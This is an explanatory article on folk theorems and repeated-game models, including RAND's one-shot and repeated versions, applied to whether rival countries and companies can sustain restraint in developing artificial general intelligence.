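# Folk theorems and the conditions for sustained restraint in repeated AGI development games

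## What game are AGI developers playing?

Folk theorems are results in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. They establish that rivals who would betray each other in a single encounter can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and value the future enough. Several governments and companies now face roughly this kind of choice as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each repeatedly chooses between restraint, which means developing more slowly and safely, and acceleration, which means developing faster with less work on the risks. A developer that holds back alone may lose the benefits of AGI to a rival, but if everyone accelerates, all of them may suffer from a system that nobody can control.

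Whether a folk theorem is useful here depends on what developers gain and lose in one round of the contest, and people who study the race disagree about that. Many describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Their critics describe a problem of trust, in which neither side wants to race but each fears that the other will.

### Basic terms

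A game has players, actions and payoffs. For example, when two petrol stations compete on opposite sides of a road, the owners are the players, each chooses a high or a low price, and each owner's payoff is the day's profit, which depends on both prices. When chance affects the outcome, game theorists use the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of winning 10 or nothing has an expected payoff of 5.

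A dominant strategy is an action that serves a player best whatever the others do. For example, a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers should guess at every question she can't solve, whatever her classmates do. Most games have no such action, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. When everyone in a country drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right gains nothing and risks a crash, so driving on the left is an equilibrium that works well, but some equilibria are bad for every player.

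The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with a bad outcome. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. The police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal earns a lighter sentence whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the four payoffs: the temptation (betraying a partner who cooperates), the reward (mutual cooperation), the punishment (mutual betrayal) and the sucker's payoff (cooperating with a partner who betrays). Any game whose payoffs rank in that order, from highest to lowest, is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the ranking matters in a single play, but the sizes of the payoffs also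 matter when the game is repeated.

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other. The stag hunt is the version that matters for AGI. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each goes for the stag if they expect help and settles for a hare if they doubt it. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, but both hunters prefer the stag. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating than by defecting.

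In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, many times. If two petrol stations set their prices every morning, an owner who undercuts her neighbour on Monday has to consider how he might respond on Tuesday. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Someone who values 100 euros next year the same as 90 euros today has a yearly δ of 0.9.

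### A one-shot race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models the race as a game in which two countries each make one choice. Each country steers its firms and can speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. The countries choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI. They are identical, with the same information and the same view of the risks and rewards.

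The country that comes first receives A, the benefits of building AGI and spreading it through the economy. The country that comes second receives B, the benefit of adopting what its rival built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the restrained country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear K, the expected loss from catastrophe (Abraham and colleagues write it c), because the dangers Abraham and colleagues have in mind, such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers, would cross borders. K is weighted by probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 points counts as 5.

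Some invented numbers make the model easier to follow. Let A be 100, B be 20, x be 0.3 and K be 5.

If both countries show restraint, each has an even chance of receiving 100 or 20 and bears no catastrophe cost, so its expected payoff is 60. If only one accelerates, it comes first with probability 0.7. Its expected payoff is 70 from winning plus 6 from losing, minus the catastrophe cost of 5, or 71. The restrained country's is 30 plus 14 minus 5, or 39. If both accelerate, their chances are even again but both bear the cost, so each expects 60 minus 5, or 55. The table gives the general formulas, with a second column of results for a catastrophe cost of 20.

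| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Acceleration | Restraint | (1 − x)A + xB − K | 71 | 56 |
| Restraint | Acceleration | xA + (1 − x)B − K | 39 | 24 |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 0.5A + 0.5B − K | 55 | 40 |

A country deciding what to do has two comparisons to make. Suppose first that its rival shows restraint. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the net gain from accelerating:

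(0.5 − x)(A − B) − K

The term before K is the first-mover gain, M, which is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first, here 0.2 × 80 = 16. A developer therefore gains by accelerating against a restrained rival if M is greater than K.

If the rival accelerates, subtracting the third row from the fourth leaves only M. The catastrophe term, K, drops out because the rival's acceleration has already brought the catastrophe about, and the country can't undo that by restraining itself. As long as M is positive, the best reply to acceleration is acceleration, so in this model mutual acceleration is an equilibrium at every value of K.

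When K is 5, M exceeds K and both comparisons favour acceleration, so acceleration is the dominant strategy. The payoffs rank 71, 60, 55, 39, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and each gets 55, though each would have got 60 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would be worth little, because each country would do better by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

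With K at 20, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone. It gets 56, less than the 60 it would get by restraining itself too. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration, and both countries prefer it. Abraham and colleagues call this case a coordination game, and in the terms above it is a stag hunt. The game changes in this way once K exceeds 16. With K still at 5, it would also change if the gap between first and second prize shrank from 80 to below 25, or if a restrained country's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to above about 0.44.

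Mutual restraint is not guaranteed even in a stag hunt. A country unsure of its rival has to weigh the loss from racing while the rival holds back (K − M) against the loss from holding back while the rival races (M). Restraint is the better choice only if the country thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above M/K. With M at 16 and K at 20, the second loss is four times the first and the threshold is 80 per cent. With K at 160, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. In this model, mutual restraint therefore becomes stable once the shared danger, K, exceeds M, and further increases in K reduce the trust that restraint requires.

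Much of this analysis depends on the assumption that a single accelerating country brings on the whole of K and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their model and note that relaxing it would change the game. Suppose the shared loss is 5 when one country accelerates and 25 when both do. Mutual acceleration then gives each country 35, less than the 39 that a restrained country gets against an accelerating one, so a country does better to hold back if the other accelerates. The game becomes chicken whenever the second accelerator adds more than M to the shared loss. In its equilibria, one country accelerates and the other holds back.

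### The dispute over the payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of the AGI race. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, warns that without intervention reckless acceleration may come to dominate measured progress. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, although the dominant equilibrium in that game is mutual sabotage. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This distinction is useful, but a developer who chooses between restraint and acceleration in the RAND model is deciding both whether to race on capabilities and whether to adopt safe practices.

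In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept two assumptions made by advocates of racing. The first is that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, strong enough to undermine even nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, winning the race would be of little benefit. A rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project's data centres and chip plants before it finishes. If the developers lost control of a system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces, it could overpower them too. If the system stayed obedient, the few people in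 charge of it would hold the same advantage over their own country's institutions, which weakens the case for racing to protect democracy.

The dispute is over the temptation payoff, which is what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman make A smaller and K larger until M falls below K. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text by making restraint the best reply even to a rival that races.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This fits their claim that treaty verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is this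 low because they set the payoff for racing alone at 2. If it were 9, the state would need to see more than an even chance.

They also concede that the good equilibrium is easily lost. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards conquest and extinction as equally bad, it will build. Restraint would be safer only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent.

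Two conditions limit the argument. First, the threat of a pre-emptive attack makes racing alone less valuable only if the rival can detect the project in time. Katzke and Futerman think a project this large would be nearly impossible to hide, but if they are wrong, one of the three dangers they describe is smaller. Second, they deliberately chose to analyze ASI rather than AGI. If AGI spreads gradually through many economies, coming first may bring no decisive advantage, which would weaken both the motive for racing and the danger they derive from it.

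*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar verdict with a smaller model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get zero. A side that builds it gains the winner's payoff if it keeps control, and its rival loses just as much. If the builder loses control, both suffer doom. When both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. Building against a rival who refrains is then worthwhile only if the probability of doom is lower than

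gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from doom)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that line and a stag hunt above it. The line is at 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post replies to two writers who hold that no agreement could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy and too tempting. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that an AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is used as soon as it is built, so a state that held back from building one has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. The post answers that this figure assumes doom is no worse than victory is good. It adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put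 the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement would be feasible if they also regard doom as at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

The algebra is right, but "feasible" is a weak claim, because restraint may still require a developer to be very confident that its rival will hold back too. The required confidence, the counterpart of M/K, is the expected gain from winning divided by the expected loss from doom. Exactly on the line, it is 100 per cent. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a developer needs to be about 90 per cent sure of its rival when the chance of doom is 11 per cent, and about 44 per cent sure when the chance is 20 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly notes that the pain of losing does not affect where the line falls. But it does affect how much confidence a developer needs once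 past the line, so Ash's worry about a secret project still applies there.

A reader's comment under the post disputes the ratio itself. The reader suggests that, for an individual leader, fast success might mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which could make winning look as large as doom. The dispute is again about the temptation payoff, and with it the size of K, which in this model is the probability of doom times its badness. The payoff of zero for mutual restraint is another departure from the RAND model, where restraint only slows development and one of the countries still gets its AGI. A case for a stable pause is therefore not automatically a case for a stable slower pace, because under a slower pace there is still a prize to win.

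Others doubt that a larger K would change anything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes the race using real options, a method for valuing the right to wait before investing. It concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays or deploys, and that a higher risk even widens the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The RAND table contains a simpler version of this argument. If the rival is certain to accelerate, K appears on both sides of the leader's comparison and cancels, so the scale of the danger matters only to a leader who thinks the rival's choice is still open.

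M is also disputed. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, say that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. Abraham and colleagues themselves allow for a second-mover advantage, in which the laggard profits from the leader's work, and for the possibility that haste could cause small accidents, a public backlash and a lost lead. Either would shrink M, and if M fell below zero, a developer's best reply to a racing rival would be not to race.

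The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the opposite objection to the model. In her essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, she argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend and assume the worst. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that moving through the pre-AGI period faster might be safer if governments and leading firms could observe each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training runs and similar signals. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold.

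Kreps disputes the sign of K. RAND's model includes a penalty for haste but none for delay. If delay also carries a penalty, K should be the difference between the two, which could be negative. With K at −5 instead of 5 in the running example, mutual acceleration yields 65 and mutual restraint yields 60, so both countries would race and would be right to. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative K and dismiss it as implausible. Kreps does find a prisoner's dilemma in the race, but it concerns openness, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. This is a serious problem for her own proposal, which relies on openness to make speed safe.

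Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself is the hazard. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Companies sometimes used to hold a new model back for many months, but outside testers now get days or weeks with one, and he attributes only part of the change to better procedures. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, little of the ambiguous period is left for racing to shorten. Kreps's nuclear precedent supports her claim that ambiguity is dangerous much better than it supports her claim that racing would end the ambiguity.

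Nobody has measured M or K, so none of these writers can settle which game the developers are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven, argues that this holds under specific conditions but leaves open whether the world currently meets them. If M is below K, rivals need assurance about each other more than they need threats.

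The running example, with M at 16 and K at 5, is the harder case. A country that accelerates alone gains 11 points over mutual restraint, but if both accelerate, each is 5 points worse off than under mutual restraint. In a single round, the 11-point gain is reason enough to accelerate. If the choice were repeated, a country might hesitate to gain 11 points once and then lose 5 in each of many later rounds. But AGI arrives only once, and the round in which it arrives may be the last. Root reports that adding repetition to the model made the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues found conditions in which restraint holds in their own repeated version. Can concern for future payoffs make restraint rational when M is greater than K?

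## What do the folk theorems prove?

The folk theorems prove that almost any outcome of a repeated game with no fixed end can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about later rounds and each gets more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. In a prisoner's dilemma, this includes permanent cooperation.

The name "folk theorem" comes from folklore, because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s but nobody had published it, so it had no author to be named after. There are now several folk theorems. Rasmusen (1992) explains that all of them show that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes, but they differ in how they define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" and in how they add up payoffs over an infinite future.

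Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied oligopolies, markets in which a few sellers face each other repeatedly. He showed that players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the single game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to outcomes that can be sustained only with harsher punishments.

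### The grim trigger

In the example of the two petrol stations, each owner earns 3 a day, in hundreds of euros, if both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, she earns 5 and her rival earns nothing. If both charge a low price, each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they set prices for only one day, both charge the low price.

Now suppose that they set their prices every morning, that each can see what the other charged before, and that there is no last day. Both follow a strategy called the grim trigger: charge the high price until anyone charges the low one, then charge the low price forever. An owner who never undercuts earns 3 every day. Since she values each day at δ times the day before, her total is

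3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she undercuts today, she earns 5 today and 1 on every later day:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Undercutting gains her 2 today and costs her 2 on every later day. When δ is 0.5, all the later days together are worth exactly as much to her as today (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1), so the gain and the loss cancel. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

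δ ≥ (temptation − reward)/(temptation − punishment)

The sucker's payoff doesn't appear, because under the grim trigger an owner considering undercutting never expects to be undercut while she charges the high price. No other strategy could keep prices high every day at a lower δ, because an owner who undercuts can always earn at least 1 a day afterwards by charging the low price, and the grim trigger already limits her to that amount.

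### Credible threats

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. The definition allows such threats because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The economist Reinhard Selten therefore proposed a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from her strategy after any history of play, including histories that never occur in equilibrium.

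The one-shot deviation principle makes this manageable to check, even though an owner can depart from a strategy in infinitely many ways, such as by undercutting in some rounds and not in others. If no player can gain by departing from her strategy in a single round and following it from then on, whatever has happened before, then no longer plan of departures can gain either.

To see why, take a plan with finitely many departures and look at the last one. After it, the player follows her strategy again, so it is a single departure and gains her nothing, and removing it leaves her no worse off. The departure before it is now the last, so it can be removed for the same reason, and so on until none is left. A plan with infinitely many departures does no better. Discounting makes the distant future almost worthless, so if such a plan were profitable, stopping it after enough rounds would still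 be profitable, which contradicts the result for finitely many departures.

For the grim trigger, this leaves two cases to check. If nobody has undercut yet, a single departure isn't profitable as long as δ is at least 0.5. Once somebody has undercut, both owners are supposed to charge the low price forever. An owner who raises her price for one day then earns 0 instead of 1 that day and doesn't change what follows. The grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least 0.5.

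Tit for tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, fails the same test. A player who uses it cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if one of two such players defected once, the other would do better to overlook it. Suppose δ is 0.8 and one owner undercuts on Monday. On Tuesday her rival copies her low price while she copies his high one, and they swap prices every day from then on. The rival earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth as much to him as a steady 2.78 a day. If he ignored the undercutting and kept his price high, he would earn 3 a day.

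### Which outcomes are possible

Game theorists usually state the folk theorems in terms of average payoffs. A player's average payoff is her discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so someone who earns 3 every day has an average of 3.

A combination of payoffs is feasible if some mix of the stage game's outcomes would produce it. For example, the owners could each average 2 if they both watched a coin toss every morning and both charged high prices on heads and low prices on tails. They couldn't both average 4, because no mix of prices gives them both that much.

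A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she knows what they are doing and responds as well as she can. The worst an owner can do to her rival is charge the low price. The rival's best response is to charge it too and earn 1, so each owner's minmax payoff is 1. No player averages less than her minmax payoff in an equilibrium, because she could get at least that much by responding as well as she can in every round. A combination of payoffs is individually rational if it gives every player more than her minmax payoff.

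The original folk theorem is that every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In the proof, the players follow whatever mix of actions produces the combination, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold her to her minmax payoff forever. Her losses in later rounds outweigh her one-time gain if δ is close enough to 1.

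This punishment isn't always credible. It is credible in the petrol example, because the worst the owners can do to each other is also what they would do anyway in a single day. But suppose an owner can also give petrol away. The table shows what she earns in each case.

| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low | Rival gives petrol away |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 5 | 1 | 0 |
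| Free | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Giving petrol away is always the worst choice for a single day, so both owners charging the low price is still the one-day equilibrium. But an owner whose rival gives petrol away can't sell any, so the minmax payoff falls from 1 to 0. If each owner threatened to answer undercutting with free petrol forever, high prices would be a Nash equilibrium at any δ of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. The harsher threat works on less patient owners, but only if they believe it, and an owner who carried it out would lose 2 a day forever to punish undercutting that had already happened.

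### Friedman's theorem

Friedman's solution uses only threats that the players would be willing to carry out. If a feasible outcome gives every player more than some equilibrium of the stage game does, players who are patient enough can sustain it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game.

In the proof, the players follow the better outcome until someone departs from it, then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because, once the punishment begins, each player is already giving her best reply to the others and cannot change their later behaviour. Before it begins, a patient player won't accept a permanent loss for a one-time gain. The grim trigger in the petrol example is a special case. Friedman claimed only that his strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that they are also subgame-perfect.

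The better outcome doesn't have to be fair. Suppose a public lottery each morning gives a 60 per cent chance that one owner, Anna, will charge the low price while the other, Ben, charges the high one, and a 40 per cent chance that both will charge the high price. Anna averages 4.2 a day and Ben averages 1.2, which is still more than the 1 a day he would earn if the arrangement collapsed. Ben is most tempted to undercut Anna on a morning when both should charge the high price. Doing so gains him 2 at once but costs him an average of 0.2 on every later day, so he keeps to the arrangement only if δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 when the benefits are split equally.

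Friedman's theorem doesn't cover outcomes that give a player less than her worst equilibrium payoff in the stage game, even if they give her more than her minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. The theorem can't show that the firms could sustain the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm acts as leader and the other gets a smaller share than it would if the two competed as equals.

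### Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem

To reach these outcomes, players have to threaten each other with minmax payoffs, and the punishers need a reason to carry out the threats. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed how to give them one when players don't discount the future. The others punish an offender just long enough to wipe out her gain, then return to the original outcome. A player who refuses to take part in a punishment is punished next, and so is anyone who refuses to punish her.

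If players discount the future, this chain of threats can break down. An owner who gives petrol away to punish her rival loses 2 a day, while the rival earns nothing. Because punishing hurts her more than it hurts him, the punishment for refusing has to be longer than the one she refused to carry out, and the next one has to be longer still. The punishments can grow forever if players don't discount, but discounting limits the cost of even an endless punishment in today's terms, so at some point no punishment is long enough.

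Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for two players avoids the problem by having both players punish each other at once. After any departure, both play their minmax strategies for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original outcome. If either departs during the punishment, it starts again from the beginning. The punishment has to be long enough to cancel the gain from the first departure, but short enough that both would rather finish it than start it over. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that such a length always exists for patient players, so any feasible outcome above both players' minmax payoffs can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

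For the petrol stations, one day of free petrol deters undercutting as well as permanently low prices do. An owner who undercuts gains 2 today, but tomorrow both stations give petrol away and she loses 1 instead of earning 3. The punishment costs her 4δ in today's terms, so undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least 0.5. If she refuses to give petrol away that day, she saves 1, but the punishment moves to the next day and costs her 4 then. She therefore accepts the punishment on the first day if δ is at least 0.25.

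The same threats can sustain outcomes that are worse for everyone than the one-day equilibrium. Suppose both owners use a public lottery to pick a quarter of all mornings at random, on which they give petrol away, and charge the low price on the rest. Each averages 0.5 a day, half of what they would earn if both charged the low price every day. But an owner who refuses to give petrol away saves 1 today and triggers a day of free petrol tomorrow, when she would otherwise have expected to earn 0.5. If δ is at least two thirds, neither owner refuses, and the giveaways continue forever.

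With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition. Fudenberg and Maskin show why with a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. Each player gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to zero by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is zero. But in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, the average payoff is at least one quarter.

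In any round, at least two of the three players must choose the same action, heads or tails, with probability at least one half, so the third can choose it too and get at least one quarter in that round. Let α be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. However the others punish this player, she averages at least α afterwards. The equilibrium must give her at least as much as she would get by departing from it, so α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα, which simplifies to α ≥ 1/4. The punishments fail because all three players always get the same payoff, so the others cannot punish one player without punishing themselves equally, or reward themselves for punishing her without rewarding her too.

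The extra condition, called full dimensionality, rules such games out. It requires the feasible payoffs to vary enough that the players can raise or lower one player's payoff without moving everyone else's in step. When someone offends, the others hold her to her minmax payoff for a while. Afterwards, everyone settles into a new arrangement that is worse for the offender than the old one and gives each punisher a small permanent bonus. A player who shirks her part in the punishment becomes the next target and loses her bonus. Patient players take part because punishing reduces their payoffs by only a limited amount, while the bonus lasts forever.

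Players may have to randomize their actions to hold another player to her minmax payoff, just as a goalkeeper has to be unpredictable on a penalty kick. Fudenberg and Maskin show that their results still hold when players can see only each other's actions, not the probabilities with which they were chosen.

### Known and unknown last rounds

All of these proofs assume that there is always a next round. Suppose instead that both petrol stations will close for good on 31 December, and both owners know it. On the last day no future profits are at stake, so both charge the low price. On 30 December, each owner knows that the other will charge the low price the next day whatever happens, so neither has a reason to keep the price high. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. This argument, called backward induction, shows that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, the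 only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect every time.

Selten's chainstore paradox has the same structure. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns. It might fight the early ones to scare off the rest, although fighting costs more than sharing the market. As the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains, the store will share the market with the last competitor anyway, because no one is left to scare. It therefore gains nothing by fighting the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor, back to the first.

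Cooperation unravels in this way because the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. In a stag hunt, hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, so the players can still threaten each other with it in the last round. Fudenberg and Maskin mention work by Benoit and Krishna, and by Friedman, showing that results like the folk theorems can hold over a limited number of rounds if the stage game has several equilibria.

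An unknown last round has a different effect from a known one. Suppose that after each day the petrol stations stay open for another day with probability p. A profit that the owners will collect only with probability p is worth p times as much to them as a certain one, so p has the same effect as a discount factor. If the owners don't otherwise discount the future, the grim trigger works whenever p is at least 0.5. At 0.5, the game lasts only two days on average, but the owners can still keep their prices high. They couldn't do so if they knew that the game would last exactly a thousand days.

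In real life, however, the number of rounds always has some upper limit. Gregory Kavka pointed out that players need only agree on such a limit for backward induction to begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years. He and a customer both know that they will never make a trillion deals, so by backward induction they should cheat each other on the first. Becker and Cudd added that the players don't even need an upper limit. If they know that the chance of another round will eventually fall low enough and stay there, they can work out when cooperation will stop being worthwhile, and backward induction then rules it out in the earlier rounds too.

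These arguments require each player to calculate the exact round in which cooperation collapses, to believe that the other has made the same calculation, and to believe that the other expects her to have made it. Relaxing these assumptions even slightly can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin consider games in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy" and will follow the grim trigger regardless of her own interests.

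Suppose that the owners don't discount the future, that each sees a 1 per cent chance that the other is crazy, and that n days remain. An owner who undercuts today earns at most 5 today and 1 on each later day, or n + 4 in total. If she keeps to the grim trigger herself, she earns 3n if the other owner is crazy. If he is sane, the worst that can happen is that he undercuts her today and both charge the low price afterwards, which leaves her with n − 1. Keeping to the grim trigger is therefore better if

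0.01 × 3n + 0.99 × (n − 1) ≥ n + 4

This is true when n is at least 250. If the stations will stay open for exactly 10,000 days, there is an equilibrium in which both owners keep their prices high for at least the first 9,751 days, although both are almost certainly sane. A small chance of craziness can also support other behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin show that by choosing a different kind of craziness, one can produce nearly any outcome that was possible in the infinite game.

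### Cooperation is possible, not assured

The folk theorems show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but they don't predict that players will cooperate. If one owner charges the low price every day whatever happens, the other can do no better than to charge it too. Mutual defection in every round is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, for any fraction from zero to one, there is also an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction of rounds. The theorems give no reason to expect people to reach one of these equilibria rather than another. The game theorist Roger Myerson suggested the name "general feasibility theorem", which describes the result better because it is about what is possible.

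The theorems also do not establish that any real player is patient enough. They guarantee only that some threshold below 1 exists, and the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the profit from undercutting rose from 5 to 50, the owners would need a δ of 47/49, or about 0.96, to keep their prices high. If instead the profit from shared high prices fell from 3 to 1.5, they would need 0.875. The best outcome can also require more patience than a worse one. Owners who take turns undercutting each other, and who switch to low prices forever if either breaks the pattern, average at most about 2.5 each instead of 3. But this arrangement holds from a δ of only 0.25, because the owner who is undercut one day earns 5 the next.

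Patience also depends on how long a round lasts. Two players with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would easily sustain cooperation in the petrol game if they could respond to each other within a year. If they could change their behaviour only once every ten years, the discount factor between rounds would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 0.35. They could then no longer sustain cooperation in every round, even though their attitude to the future hadn't changed. With these payoffs, they need to be able to respond within about six and a half years.

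Finally, the versions of Friedman and of Fudenberg and Maskin assume that everyone can see what the others did in the past and that the stage game is the same in every round. Other folk theorems cover hidden actions and games that change over time, but they need further conditions. In the petrol game, an owner who undercuts gains one day of extra profit, and the next morning both owners face the same choice as before. If undercutting once could win the whole market and end the competition permanently, the threat of low prices tomorrow would be a much weaker deterrent.

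## When does restraint hold if AGI can end the game in any round?

In the repeated version of the RAND model, two countries can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and each would respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating too. The chance of arrival has to be below a threshold that depends on the payoffs, which is about 37 per cent a round in the running example with modest returns added for the rounds before AGI. If the countries can't respond to each other, restraint fails in that example however small the chance is.

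Abraham and colleagues built this version because a standard repeated game doesn't allow for an event that happens only once and ends the race.

### Payoffs before and after AGI

In each round, each country chooses restraint or acceleration. AGI then arrives with a fixed probability h, whatever they chose. (Abraham and colleagues use p for the probability that AGI doesn't arrive, so h is 1 − p.) If AGI arrives, the game ends and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, which depend on what each chose in that round. Otherwise, each receives an interim payoff from that round's incremental progress, and they choose again.

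The interim payoff is C for each country if both show restraint and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns F and the restrained country earns E. Let C be 3, D be 1, E be 0 and F be 5, the same as the petrol stations' daily profits from high and low prices. These figures are invented, like those for A, B, x and K, because Abraham and colleagues give no numerical example. The thresholds calculated from them are therefore illustrations, not estimates.

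| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if AGI arrives (u) | Payoff if it doesn't (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 60 | C = 3 |
| Acceleration | Restraint | 71 | F = 5 |
| Restraint | Acceleration | 39 | E = 0 |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 55 | D = 1 |

Progress doesn't accumulate in this model. A country that has accelerated ten times is no more likely to win in the eleventh round than a rival accelerating for the first time. The catastrophe cost also depends only on the choices made in the round when AGI arrives, so ten rounds of acceleration add nothing to it if AGI arrives in the eleventh and both countries are showing restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a race that also ends at a random time, but in which past choices affect the outcome. Each unsafe choice moves a player 1.5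 steps forward instead of 1, and a winner's risk of a setback grows with the share of its choices that were unsafe. The RAND assumption is simpler, and it limits what a country can gain by accelerating before its rival reacts.

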